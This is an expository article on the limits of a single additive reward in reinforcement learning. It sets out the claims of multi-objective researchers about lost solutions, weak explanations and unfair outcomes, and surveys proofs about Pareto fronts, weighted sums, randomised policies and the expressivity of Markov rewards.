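# The limits of a single additive reward in reinforcement learning: lost solutions, weak explanations and unfair outcomes

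## What a single additive reward is and the three claims against it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes its situation (the state), takes an action and receives a number (the reward) that measures how well it is doing. Over many attempts it changes its behaviour to maximise the sum of its rewards. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play chess and Go at champion level, to control robots and to train language models.

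Most practical problems involve more than one objective. The operator of a reservoir with a hydroelectric dam wants to generate power, supply water to the farms downstream and prevent floods. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2022) describes the common solution, which is to combine these objectives into one number. The agent gains points for the power generated at each step, loses points whenever the farms go short of water and loses many more for a flood. It then maximises the total. Multi-objective reinforcement learning is a subfield that keeps the objectives as separate numbers. Its researchers argue that combining them can prevent the agent from finding good solutions, hide the reasons behind its decisions and lead to unfair outcomes for some of the people affected.

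### One number or a list of numbers

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution of starting states, a reward function and a discount factor γ. The discount factor lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

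A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For every state it gives the probability of each action. The return G is the discounted sum of rewards over one run, and the value V of a policy is its expected return, the average over all the runs it could produce:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \qquad\qquad V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, G \mid \pi \,\right]$$

A scalar additive reward gives the agent one number at each time step, and the agent maximises the expected (discounted) sum of these numbers. Each policy therefore has a single value, so any two policies are directly comparable and the best policy is the one with the highest value.

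The multi-objective Markov decision process changes one part of this. As Hayes and colleagues define it, the reward function returns a vector, a list of d numbers with one entry for each objective. Everything built on the reward becomes a list too, so a policy now has a value vector:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t \;\middle|\; \pi \right]$$

Lists do not line up from worst to best the way numbers do. One policy may generate more power and another may leave the farms better supplied. Some comparisons are still easy, and the notion of Pareto dominance picks them out. Policy π dominates policy π′ if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

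$$V^{\pi}_i \ge V^{\pi'}_i \text{ for every } i, \quad\text{and}\quad V^{\pi}_i > V^{\pi'}_i \text{ for some } i$$

The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Someone who cares about all the objectives has no reason to choose a policy off the front, because some other policy does better on at least one objective and no worse on the rest.

Suppose that only three plans are available and that their values on two objectives are (10, 0) for plan A, (0, 10) for plan B and (4, 4) for plan C. The two values could also be the benefits that two people receive. In every pair of plans, each plan is better on one objective and worse on the other. No plan dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front, and choosing between them requires further information about what matters to whom.

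That information takes the form of a utility function u, a rule that turns a vector of outcomes into one number expressing how good it is for the user. When the outcomes belong to different people, economists speak of a welfare function instead. The simplest utility function is the weighted sum, which the literature calls linear scalarisation:

$$u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) = w_1 V^{\pi}_1 + w_2 V^{\pi}_2 + \dots + w_d V^{\pi}_d$$

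The weights are positive and add up to 1, and each is the value of one unit of its objective. This form is clearly right in some cases. For example, Hayes and colleagues note that if every objective is a quantity of goods to buy or sell on an open market, the prices are the weights. A utility function can also be non-linear, such as the smaller of two objective values or a curve that flattens once there is enough of something.

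### Three places to apply the utility function

Once u is not a weighted sum, it matters at what point someone applies it. The utility of expected returns (SER, from "scalarised expected returns") averages the returns over many runs first and then applies u. The expected utility of returns (ESR) applies u to the returns of each run and then averages:

$$\text{SER: } \; u\!\left(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t\Big]\right) \qquad\qquad \text{ESR: } \; \mathbb{E}\left[u\Big(\sum_{t} \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t\Big)\right]$$

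Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a daily commute. An employee with a relaxed employer can be late on some days if the average trip is acceptable, which is the SER view. An employee who is fined for each late arrival needs to arrive on time on every trip, which is the ESR view. The ESR view also fits a patient who will undergo a treatment only once.

There is a third place. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, point out that ordinary reinforcement learning in effect applies the utility function to the reward vector at every step and adds up the results:

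$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, u(\mathbf{r}_t)\right]$$

For a weighted sum the three formulas agree, so the same policy is best under all of them. For other utility functions they can give very different values. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) shows this with a toy problem. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step the agent chooses between (4, 0) and (0, 4). The utility function is the smaller of the two totals, a crude measure of fairness, and there is no discounting. A policy that ignores the first reward and tosses a coin at the second step has expected returns of (4, 4), so its SER is 4. Half its runs end at (4, 4), with utility 4, and the other half end at (8, 0) or (0, 8), with utility 0, so its ESR is 2. Applied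 step by step, the same utility function gives 0 for every policy, because every single reward has a zero in it, so an agent trained this way would have nothing to learn from.

The best policy for ESR is to look at the first payment and then choose the opposite one, which yields (4, 4) every time and a utility of 4. But the agent has to remember the first payment, because the state at the second step is the same whichever payment came first. Vamplew and Foale show that any policy based only on the state gets an ESR of 2.

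The example also shows why non-linear utility is a problem for most algorithms. They rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a decision into the immediate reward plus the value of what follows. This split works only if the utility of the summed rewards equals the sum of their separate utilities. In the example, (4, 0) followed by (0, 4) adds up to (4, 4), which has a utility of 4, but each reward has a utility of 0 on its own.

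A defender of scalar reward could reply that the designer can give the agent no reward during the run and then, at the end, a reward equal to the smaller of the two totals. An agent that maximises this reward maximises the ESR exactly. But the reward depends on the history of the run, so it is not a Markov reward (one that depends only on the current state and action) unless the designer adds the running totals to the state. To compute it, the designer also has to track the two objectives separately until the end of the run, which is most of what advocates of multi-objective methods ask for.

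An agent that relies on running totals must keep receiving rewards after training, or it loses track of the totals. Vamplew and Foale, who are themselves on the multi-objective side, were the first in their field to point this out. The requirement is easy to meet in a video game, but robots learning to fold clothes or open doors have needed thermal cameras, motion-capture systems or accelerometers to compute their rewards. An agent with an ordinary scalar reward doesn't need those instruments once training ends. A learned model of the rewards can replace them, but imperfectly. In the toy problem, such a model would predict (2, 2) for the first payment, the average of the two possibilities, and the agent would again have to guess.

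### The engineer's loop and its five problems

In practice, few people start from a utility function. Hayes and colleagues describe a loop in which an engineer assigns numbers to events, trains the agent, watches what it does, then adjusts the numbers and retrains it until the behaviour is acceptable. They list five problems with this loop.

(a) The search is a "semi-blind manual process". The engineer sees only the policies produced by the rewards tried so far, stops after finding an acceptable one, and may miss a much better one.

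(b) The wrong people make the decision. A government or water authority ought to choose between power and irrigation, but the engineer makes that choice when setting the rewards. The engineer also has to guess at the effects, because doubling the reward for power does not double the power produced.

(c) A single reward makes an agent's decisions harder to explain. Suppose a robot destroys a vase and the owner asks why it did not swerve. An agent with one combined value can report that swerving would have lowered that value by 3.451. An agent with separate values could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the probability of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. The owner can then dispute the estimate, or accept it and object to the priorities.

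(d) Some preferences cannot be expressed as a single additive reward. If the right utility function is non-linear, applying it in advance breaks the additivity that many algorithms depend on. Hayes and colleagues concede that the loss may be small in some domains. They are more worried about ethical questions, where many people may refuse to combine moral and economic factors. They also say, in one sentence, that a single reward may be difficult or impossible to design where several participants should receive fair outcomes.

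(e) When people's priorities change, an agent trained on one combination of objectives has to be retrained, whereas a system that has learned several policies can switch to another.

They also mention that each round of the loop uses data and computing time, so a method that seems to need little of either per run may need a lot overall. Research papers seldom report this.

The evidence they offer here is modest. The example of the vase and the dog is invented, and their one real comparison concerns a wet clutch, a machine part that should engage both quickly and smoothly. Van Vaerenbergh and colleagues (2012) trained a controller with a scalar reward and got acceptable results. Brys and colleagues (2013) then tried several utility functions with various settings, and some of the resulting policies were better than the original ones. This fits problem (a) well but is weaker evidence for (d),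 because a more persistent engineer with scalar rewards might have found some of the same improvements.

Three claims can be drawn from this list, and it helps to state them more exactly than the critics usually do.

1. Lost solutions: in some problems there are policies that the users would prefer and that an agent maximising a scalar additive reward will not deliver, either because no such reward makes them the best choice or because the engineer's loop never arrives at one that does.
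2. Weak explanations: people understand, predict or correct an agent less well when it has learned one combined value than when it has learned a separate value for each objective.
3. Unfair outcomes: when the objectives are the interests of different people, maximising a scalar additive reward can leave some of them with much less than a fair policy would give them, and the designer may be unable to repair this by adjusting the reward.

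The claim about lost solutions combines (a) and (d). It covers both cases where no suitable reward exists, which is a mathematical matter, and cases where the engineer did not find one that does, which depends on time, tools and patience. The claim about explanations is (c), with an explicit comparison to what people actually understand. The claim about fairness comes from only one sentence under (d), though Hayes and colleagues cite earlier work for it. Problems (b) and (e), about who decides and what happens when priorities change, concern how a system is handled more than how good any one policy is. They bear on the three claims mainly because both are reasons to keep the objectives separate for longer.

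### The case for one number, and the reply

The best-known defence of scalar reward is *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). It makes a broader proposal, that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising a reward in a rich environment. In one example, an agent earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. The paper suggests that to do this really well, the agent might have to understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually found a company.

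Silver and colleagues write that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", along with trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They count multi-objective learning among the specialised variants of the reward problem, and argue that a solution to a specialised problem does not usually generalise, while a solution to the general problem also solves the special cases. In a footnote they separate their own hypothesis from the older "reward hypothesis", the conjecture that rewards can represent all goals. Their argument therefore does not depend on what a scalar can express.

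Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), several of whom also wrote the practical guide, answer both remarks in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They agree that a weighted sum yields a scalar, but point out that some policies on a Pareto front may not be best for any choice of weights, and that a strict order of priorities (safety first, then cost among equally safe options) does not reduce to a single number. On generality, they reply that a scalar is a vector with one entry, so a method for vectors also handles scalars, while compressing a vector into a scalar loses information.

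They add that an agent which observes only the combined reward learns only about that combination. For example, a self-driving car's reward might combine travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use. If fuel becomes much more expensive, someone has to rewrite the reward and retrain the car. A car that had learned policies for several weightings could switch policies immediately. Their other arguments are about oversight. They say that a single-objective system can explain little about an action beyond the fact that it maximised the reward, and that unrestricted pursuit of one simple quantity, such as pebbles, is dangerous.

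The two sides mean different things by "general". Silver and colleagues mean one objective that covers every environment. They also let the environment, which emits the reward, depend on the whole history of the interaction, so the reward given at the end of a run in the toy problem above would count as a scalar reward in their sense. Vamplew and colleagues are referring to the number of entries in the reward. Both can be right, since a multi-objective agent must also choose in the end, and Hayes and colleagues note that a known utility function puts all policies into a single order. The two sides still disagree about when the objectives are combined, who combines them, and whether the result can be split into independent rewards for each step. The mathematics supports the critics on the last point, at least for Markov rewards. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that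 a scalar Markov reward can reproduce a multi-objective ranking of policies only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum.

Vamplew and colleagues also concede two points that defenders of a single reward could use more than they do. They accept that some abilities, such as learning from experience and imitation, do not require vector rewards. They also argue that separate rewards are easier to design than a single good one, but grant that this is a practical consideration and not an argument against a theoretical hypothesis.

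Both sides have since restated their views. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) write that pursuing a single reward signal does not, on the surface, seem to meet the needs of a general-purpose AI that users can steer. They propose a neural network that computes the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. For a user who wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, and adjust the combination over time based on the user's reported satisfaction. This partly addresses problems (b) and (e), since the user has a say and the combination can change. However, it leaves problem (c) largely unchanged, because the network still outputs one scalar reward and the proposal does not require the agent to learn separate values for sleep and steps.

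In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Vamplew, Foale and colleagues make a milder claim than in 2022, that aligning an agent through scalar rewards "may be problematic" when there are several conflicting values or stakeholders. *LEMUR* (2026) presents a method for learning several rewards from people's preferences, on the premise that collapsing a vector into a scalar discards useful structure. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) also criticizes scalar reward, but finds the main difficulty in goals that include a limit, such as gathering food while keeping risk within a budget. It considers having several objectives less of a problem, because a fixed rule can merge many drives into one number.

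Mertens and colleagues offer the most interesting restatement, because they also criticise their own side. They call the scalar additive reward a potentially "highly limiting assumption", but argue that SER and ESR are each insufficient too. In their example, a firm assigns three workers to three tasks involving toxic substances. A dose can do harm within a day, over a month or over years, and a responsible employer has to watch all three periods. The most skilled worker takes in about 17.5 units a day on the most toxic task, which is below the daily harm threshold of around 25 units. Over a 30-day month that comes to 525 units, well above the monthly threshold of around 400. A utility function applied only at each step misses the monthly excess, and one applied only to monthly totals can miss a single dangerous day. If this is right, a vector reward is not enough by itself, and the usual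 multi-objective criteria also leave out things that users care about.

### What each kind of evidence could show

The first half of the claim about lost solutions is that no additive reward makes a certain policy the best choice, and only a proof can establish that. A proof also makes clear whether the weights are fixed, whether the policy may choose by chance, and whether the reward may depend on history. A defender of additive rewards might avoid the result by changing one of these conditions. However, a proof doesn't show how often such cases occur. One contrived decision problem is enough for a theorem, which leaves open whether problems involving reservoirs or clutches have the same property.

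Simulations can measure how much utility is lost in a particular environment, and how much data and computing time it takes to avoid the loss. Beating one hastily chosen scalar reward is very weak evidence for a vector method, so the scalar approach should get the same number of attempts and the same budget. The researcher also chooses the utility function used to score the methods, and a non-linear one will tend to favour methods built for non-linear utility.

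For the claim about explanations, mathematics can show only that separate values contain more information than their sum. Finding out whether people use the extra information requires experiments in which they predict an agent's next action, find its mistakes or decide when to trust it. More numbers could also confuse them.

The claim that a single additive reward produces unfair outcomes depends on a premise about what counts as fair. Proofs can establish which welfare functions a sum of rewards cannot represent, and simulations can measure who gets how much, but neither can show that a distribution is unfair. Someone who believes that only the total benefit matters could accept all the simulation results and still see no fault in the scalar reward.

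Language model training offers a test at a much larger scale, but the rewards are themselves estimates learned from human judgements. This makes the results harder to interpret, because an improvement from using several rewards might come entirely from measuring each quality more accurately rather than from better trade-offs.

Studies of engineering practice can test the description of how engineers work that Hayes and colleagues start from. If engineers mostly stop at the first acceptable behaviour, they miss solutions even in problems where a good scalar reward exists. If they already compare many weightings and check each objective separately before release, problem (a) is smaller than the guide suggests, and the case against scalar reward must rely more on the proofs.

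## Proofs about which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

Take again the three plans with values (10, 0) for A, (0, 10) for B and (4, 4) for C. All three are on the Pareto front, and someone who wants both objectives to do reasonably well would choose C. An engineer who combines the objectives with weights w and 1 − w gives the plans these scores:

$$A:\; 10w \qquad\quad B:\; 10(1-w) \qquad\quad C:\; 4w + 4(1-w) = 4$$

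Plan C scores 4 whatever the weights are. Either w or 1 − w is at least ½, so the better of A and B always scores at least 5. An agent that maximises the weighted sum will therefore never choose C, whichever weights it uses.

The result applies to weighted sums, not to every scalar reward. An engineer who already knew about plan C could reward the agent directly for choosing it, and separate theorems address which preferences a scalar reward can express in general. But weighted sums are by far the most popular way to combine objectives in these problems, according to Grand-Clément's lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

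### Dents in the Pareto front

The reason is easiest to see on a graph where each plan is a point, with the first objective on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. All points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and the weights determine its slope. The best plan is the last point the line reaches as it moves away from the origin. With equal weights, the line is parallel to the segment from A to B and reaches both points at once, while any other weights make it reach one of them after the other. C lies on the origin's side of that segment, so the line always passes C before it reaches at least one of them.

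C would have to be better to win. At (5, 5) it would tie with A and B under equal weights, and at (6, 6) it would be the best plan for every w between 0.4 and 0.6.

In ordinary geometry, a set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and the convex hull of some points is the smallest convex set that contains them. For points on a page, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. The multi-objective literature uses the term more narrowly. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, define the convex hull of a set of policies Π as the policies that are best for at least one choice of weights:

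$$CH(\Pi) = \{\, \pi \in \Pi : \text{for some } \mathbf{w},\;\; \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \ge \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \text{ for all } \pi' \in \Pi \,\}$$

A convex coverage set is a subset of this hull that contains a best policy for every choice of weights. It can leave out duplicates and policies that only tie for best. For the three plans, the hull and the coverage set both consist of A and B. The parts of a Pareto front outside the hull are its concave regions, which look like dents on the graph.

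Roijers and colleagues give a similar example about mining. A company can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with both but less in total. The owner prefers the mixed site because it partly satisfies two groups of clients. If the total there is low enough, no prices for the two minerals would make it the most valuable site. The owner's preference then implies a non-linear utility function.

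A dent doesn't have to be deep. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, construct a one-step problem with four actions worth (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.65, 0.3). The fourth action dominates the third, and the other three are on the Pareto front. With weight λ on the first objective, the fourth action scores 0.3 + 0.35λ, while the first scores λ and the second always scores 0.5. The fourth comes closest at λ = 0.5, where it scores 0.475, and it never wins. (The paper names the third action as the missed one, but by its own numbers it is the fourth.)

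### Randomised policies fill the dents

Suppose the agent may toss a fair coin and follow plan A on heads and plan B on tails. Its expected returns are then (5, 5), which is better than plan C on both objectives. Any lottery between A and B that gives A a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 dominates C. C is therefore no longer on the Pareto front when the agent may choose at random, and someone who cares only about expected returns loses nothing by missing it.

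This holds far beyond the example. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) proved in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality* that the value vectors of randomised policies form a convex set, so the set has no dents. Qiu and colleagues proved two sharper propositions for problems with finitely many states and actions, a fixed starting state and a fixed number of steps.

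1. The value vectors of all randomised policies form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners.
2. The policies that maximise a weighted sum for some strictly positive weights are exactly the Pareto-optimal policies. If the agent may use only deterministic policies, every maximiser is still Pareto optimal, but some Pareto-optimal policies may maximise no weighted sum.

The proof of the first proposition describes a policy by how often it does each thing. Let θ_h(s, a) be the probability that the agent is in state s at step h and takes action a. The value on objective i is then a plain sum:

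$$V_i = \sum_{h}\sum_{s}\sum_{a} \theta_h(s,a)\, r_{i,h}(s,a)$$

The numbers θ satisfy finitely many linear conditions: they are non-negative, they add up to 1 at each step, and the probability of arriving in a state equals the total probability of the actions taken there. The set of θ that meet these conditions is therefore a polytope. Each such θ comes from a policy that takes action a in state s at step h with probability θ_h(s, a) divided by the total for that state. Since the values are linear in θ, the set of value vectors is also a polytope. Policies must be allowed to randomise, because a deterministic policy puts all the probability of a state on one action and most θ do not.

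For the second proposition, the idea is that a flat plane can rest against a polytope at any Pareto-optimal point, with the rest of the polytope on or below it. The coefficients of that plane are the weights. Grand-Clément proves the same step more compactly with linear programming. Let R be a Pareto-optimal value vector, and look for the reachable vector R′ with the largest total among those at least as good as R on every objective. Only R itself qualifies, because any other candidate would dominate it. The duality theorem of linear programming then supplies a price λ_i ≥ 0 for each objective, such that R maximises

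$$\sum_i (1+\lambda_i)\, R'_i$$

over everything reachable. The weights are 1 + λ_i, and all of them are positive.

This last claim depends on the flat faces. In a polytope, every Pareto optimal point maximises some weighted sum whose weights are all positive. If the reachable set were instead a quarter disc centred at the origin, the point (0, 1) would be Pareto optimal but would maximise a weighted sum only if the first objective had weight zero.

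In *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) study discounted returns, assuming that the agent has some chance of starting in every state. They prove that the reachable set is a polytope whose corners are deterministic policies, and that two corners joined by an edge differ in the action taken in a single state, except in problems with exact numerical coincidences. In *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, Luo and Pappas (2026) prove similar results for long-run averages. They assume that under every policy the system settles into one recurring set of states, so the average does not depend on the starting state.

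Grand-Clément's version for discounted returns also allows policies that use the whole history of a run. Memory does not enlarge the set of reachable expected returns, because randomised policies based only on the current state already cover it. This result assumes that all objectives share the same transition probabilities, which holds for an ordinary vector reward but not when each objective is the return under a different hypothesis about how the world works. In Grand-Clément's example of the second kind, always taking the first action yields (1, 0), while taking the first action and then the second yields (1, 2). A policy that sees only the current state cannot make that switch reliably. If policies may use history, the reachable set is still convex, but finding the best policy for given weights becomes NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

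For ordinary vector rewards, then, the three-plan example doesn't support the claim about lost solutions if the user cares about expected returns and accepts a lottery, but either condition can fail.

### When the lottery is not an acceptable substitute

No single run of the lottery yields (5, 5). Each run yields (10, 0) or (0, 10). Whether this matters depends on where the utility function applies. With the smaller of the two values as the utility, the plans compare as follows:

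| Choice | Expected returns | Utility of expected returns (SER) | Expected utility of returns (ESR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Plan B | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Plan C | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Even lottery over A and B | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

The lottery is best under SER, but plan C is best under ESR, and mixing it with any other plan makes it worse. No weights select plan C, so a weighted sum misses this user's best plan under ESR, and randomising does not help. The theorems remain true, but they are about expected returns, and under ESR this user cares about expected utility. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar point about algorithms that use only expected returns. They extend Pareto optimality to whole distributions of returns, and mention autonomous driving as a case where the distribution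 matters.

The objection is weaker when the same decision comes up many times within a run. Roijers and colleagues discuss a problem adapted from White (1982), with one state and three actions that give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the third action, the apparent compromise, yields (10, 10). Alternating between the first two is deterministic and yields about (15.8, 14.2) in every run. Alternating gives more of both rewards whenever the discount factor is above 0.5.

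Tossing a coin at every step does nearly as well, averaging (15, 15) with a standard deviation of about 3.4 in each objective's return. If the agent tosses a coin only once, at the start, and sticks to one action, the averages are the same but every run ends at (30, 0) or (0, 30). The two ways of randomising are equivalent under SER, but the difference could be decisive under ESR. The worry about lotteries therefore applies mainly to decisions made once or rarely, and to runs too short for the outcomes to balance.

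Random choice is also unacceptable in some settings. Roijers and colleagues suggest that flipping a coin to decide a patient's treatment may be inappropriate. Grand-Clément adds that randomising leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which is hard to explain to the doctors who have to carry it out. A lottery can be defended as fair because it can give everyone the same chance, but that does not help a patient who wants the better-supported treatment.

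If only deterministic policies are acceptable, the dents return, and their depth depends on the problem. In a problem with thousands of states, changing the action in one state will often make little difference to the values. Li and colleagues' result about neighbouring corners therefore gives some reason to hope that the gaps between neighbouring deterministic policies, and so the dents, would be small. This is not guaranteed, however. The three-plan example has only one state, so changing the action there changes the whole plan, and in a larger problem the important choice may still be a single decision at the start.

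The survey by Roijers and colleagues reaches a conclusion surprisingly favourable to weighted sums, given that three of the four later co-wrote *Scalar reward is not enough*. They classify problems by whether the utility function is linear and whether policies may be random, and they apply utility to expected returns. Under this scheme, a designer who wants a set of policies ready for any user needs the full Pareto front only when utility may be non-linear and policies must be deterministic. In all other cases, a convex coverage set of deterministic policies is enough.

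### Ties, jumps and flat stretches

Even where a lottery is acceptable, setting the weights does not produce it. The point (5, 5) is optimal only under equal weights, where plan A, plan B and every mixture of them score exactly 5, so no weighted sum makes it the only best choice. Standard algorithms usually return a deterministic policy, because an ordinary scalar problem always has an optimal one. The engineer will therefore probably get A or B instead of the mixture.

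Qiu and colleagues regard this as the main weakness of weighted sums when policies may be random. Whenever a stretch of the Pareto front is flat, all the policies on it share the same weights, so the weights cannot tell the agent which one the user wants. They recommend Tchebycheff scalarisation instead. This method starts from the best value achievable on each objective separately, here 10 and 10, and minimises the largest weighted shortfall from it (leaving out a tiny constant that the exact definition includes):

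$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_i \; \lambda_i \left( V_i^{*} - V_i^{\pi} \right)$$

For lotteries over A and B, a weight of 0.3 on the first objective selects the lottery that gives A a probability of 0.3, with expected returns of (3, 7). Each weight selects a different lottery. If lotteries are forbidden, the same rule selects plan C for any weight between 0.375 and 0.625. But the formula is non-linear, so an engineer cannot apply it to each reward and add up the results. Qiu and colleagues provide learning algorithms for randomised policies and leave an efficient method for deterministic ones as an open question.

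A small change in the weights of a weighted sum can also reverse the outcome. With w = 0.49 the agent chooses plan B and delivers (0, 10), and with w = 0.51 it chooses plan A and delivers (10, 0). No outcome in between is available. By contrast, raising the probability of A in a lottery from 0.49 to 0.51 only moves the expected returns from (4.9, 5.1) to (5.1, 4.9).

This jump does not show up in the score. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the best achievable weighted score is a convex, piecewise-linear function of the weights. Its graph consists of straight pieces joined at kinks. One policy is optimal along each piece, and the optimal policy changes at each kink. In the three-plan example, the graph is a V with its lowest point at w = 0.5. The score is 5.1 on both sides of the jump, so an engineer who watches only the total would not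 notice that the values of the two objectives had swapped. Near a kink, small errors in what the agent has learned could also determine which policy it ends up with.

Between the kinks, changing the weight does not change the best policy. Luo and Pappas study a sensor that reports on an unstable pendulum robot over an unreliable radio link. The aim is to minimise both the average estimation error and the share of time steps in which the sensor transmits. The weight is the penalty for each transmission. Under each of the best policies, the sensor transmits once a certain number of steps have passed since the last successful update. When 30% of messages get through, one such policy is optimal for every weight between 108.7 and 178.1. An engineer who tried weights of 110, 140 and 170 would get the same behaviour three times and might conclude that no other trade-off was possible. The jumps between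 policies are small here, since neighbouring policies on the front wait for nearly the same number of steps.

In the same study, Luo and Pappas also replace the fixed penalty on transmission with one that rises steeply once the sensor transmits often, to represent wear on the hardware. The best policy is then a mixture of two of the waiting rules, on the edge of the front between them. A single fixed penalty can make that policy tie with its neighbours but cannot make it the only optimum. This is the (5, 5) problem in a more realistic setting.

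### Building the front from a few policies

Once the corners of the front are known, the rest is easy to reach, at least with two objectives. In *Constructing Stochastic Mixture Policies for Episodic Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2009) proposed choosing one policy at random from a small set of deterministic ones at the start of each run. The mixture's expected returns are the average of its members' expected returns, weighted by their probabilities. Roijers and colleagues explain why these mixtures cover the whole front when the set is a convex coverage set. Mixtures can reach every point on the surface between the corners. A policy above that surface would score higher than every policy in the set for some choice of weights. No such policy can exist, because the set already contains a deterministic policy that is best for those weights, and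 ordinary scalar problems always have a deterministic best policy.

The mixture has to use neighbouring corners to stay on the front. If the available policies have values (10, 0), (7, 7) and (0, 10), an even lottery over the first and third yields (5, 5), which the second policy dominates. An even lottery over the first and second yields (8.5, 3.5), which is on the front.

Luo and Pappas prove that a user never needs to mix more deterministic policies than there are objectives to get an optimal policy, provided that utility depends on the expected values and always rises when one objective improves and the others stay the same. The policies at two neighbouring corners differ in only one state, so the agent can mix them by tossing a weighted coin each time it reaches that state, instead of choosing one policy at the start of the run. The right weighting depends on how often each policy returns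 to that state. For example, if the first policy returns every two steps and the second every four, and the user wants the exact midpoint of their long-run averages, the agent should choose the first with probability ⅔, because its cycles are half as long.

Defenders of scalar reward can therefore reasonably reply that a designer could train a handful of agents, each on its own weighted sum, and choose among them at random. But the designer would still have to find the right weights among infinitely many. Roijers and colleagues argue that a procedure guaranteed to cover all the weights in finitely many runs would essentially be a multi-objective method that uses scalar methods as components. Li and colleagues describe one such procedure, Optimistic Linear Support, which chooses each new weight where the current set of policies could improve most. To set the odds of choosing each agent, the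 designer also needs to know each policy's value on each objective, so the rewards must stay separate at least during evaluation.

With three or more objectives, the corners alone don't determine the Pareto front, because some of the faces between them lie on it and others do not. Li and colleagues solve a single scalar problem to find one corner, then move from corner to corner by changing the action in one state at a time, and check which edges and faces belong to the front. The method found every face in their tests of the complete front, which had three objectives, five or eight states and five to seven actions. It requires the exact value of every policy it visits, but an agent learning in a large environment has only estimates.

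## Proofs about which preferences a scalar reward can express

No weighted sum selects plan C, but a reward of 1 for choosing C and 0 for choosing A or B makes it the best plan. Proving that solutions are lost therefore requires a result that covers every Markov reward, not just combinations of the original objectives.

A scalar reward that makes the right policy optimal usually exists, but there is often none that ranks all policies correctly, including the bad ones.

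### Making the right policy optimal

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, make any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state optimal by giving the agent +1 when it takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 when it takes any other. This works even for a policy deep in a concave region of a Pareto front. But the designer must already know the right action in every state, which removes the need for reinforcement learning.

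Preferences for policies that randomise are harder to express. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate show which sets of policies can be the optimal ones under a Markov reward. Each such set consists of all the policies that keep to a fixed list of permitted actions in each state. Therefore, no Markov reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would score just as well. For the same reason, no Markov reward can make the even lottery over plans A and B score higher than both plans.

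A scalar reward also cannot express the task "always go in the same direction", for a related reason. If always going left and always going right are both optimal, then so is going left in some states and right in others, which the task rules out.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study which tasks a designer can convey to a learning agent through a reward. A task can be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies or a partial ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

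Their simplest example has two states with the same two actions, a₁ and a₂, in each. Alice accepts the two policies that take different actions in the two states and rejects the two that take the same action in both. Suppose the agent moves back and forth between the states whatever it does. The value of a policy is then the sum of what it earns in one state and what it earns in the other, so for any Markov reward

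$$V(a_1,a_2) + V(a_2,a_1) = V(a_1,a_1) + V(a_2,a_2)$$

Both acceptable policies cannot be better than both unacceptable ones, because the left side would then be larger than the right.

Abel and colleagues also provide efficient algorithms that take a finite environment and a task, and either construct a suitable reward or report that none exists. A designer with a complete model of a small problem can therefore check whether a reward can express the task.

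*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows what a vector reward adds here. A policy is acceptable if its expected return on each objective reaches its threshold. In the two-state example, a₂ earns (1, −1), a₁ earns (0, 0), the thresholds are 2 and −8, and the discount factor is 0.9. Always taking a₂ yields (10, −10), which misses the second threshold, and never taking it yields (0, 0), which misses the first. The two acceptable policies yield roughly (5, −5), which meets both.

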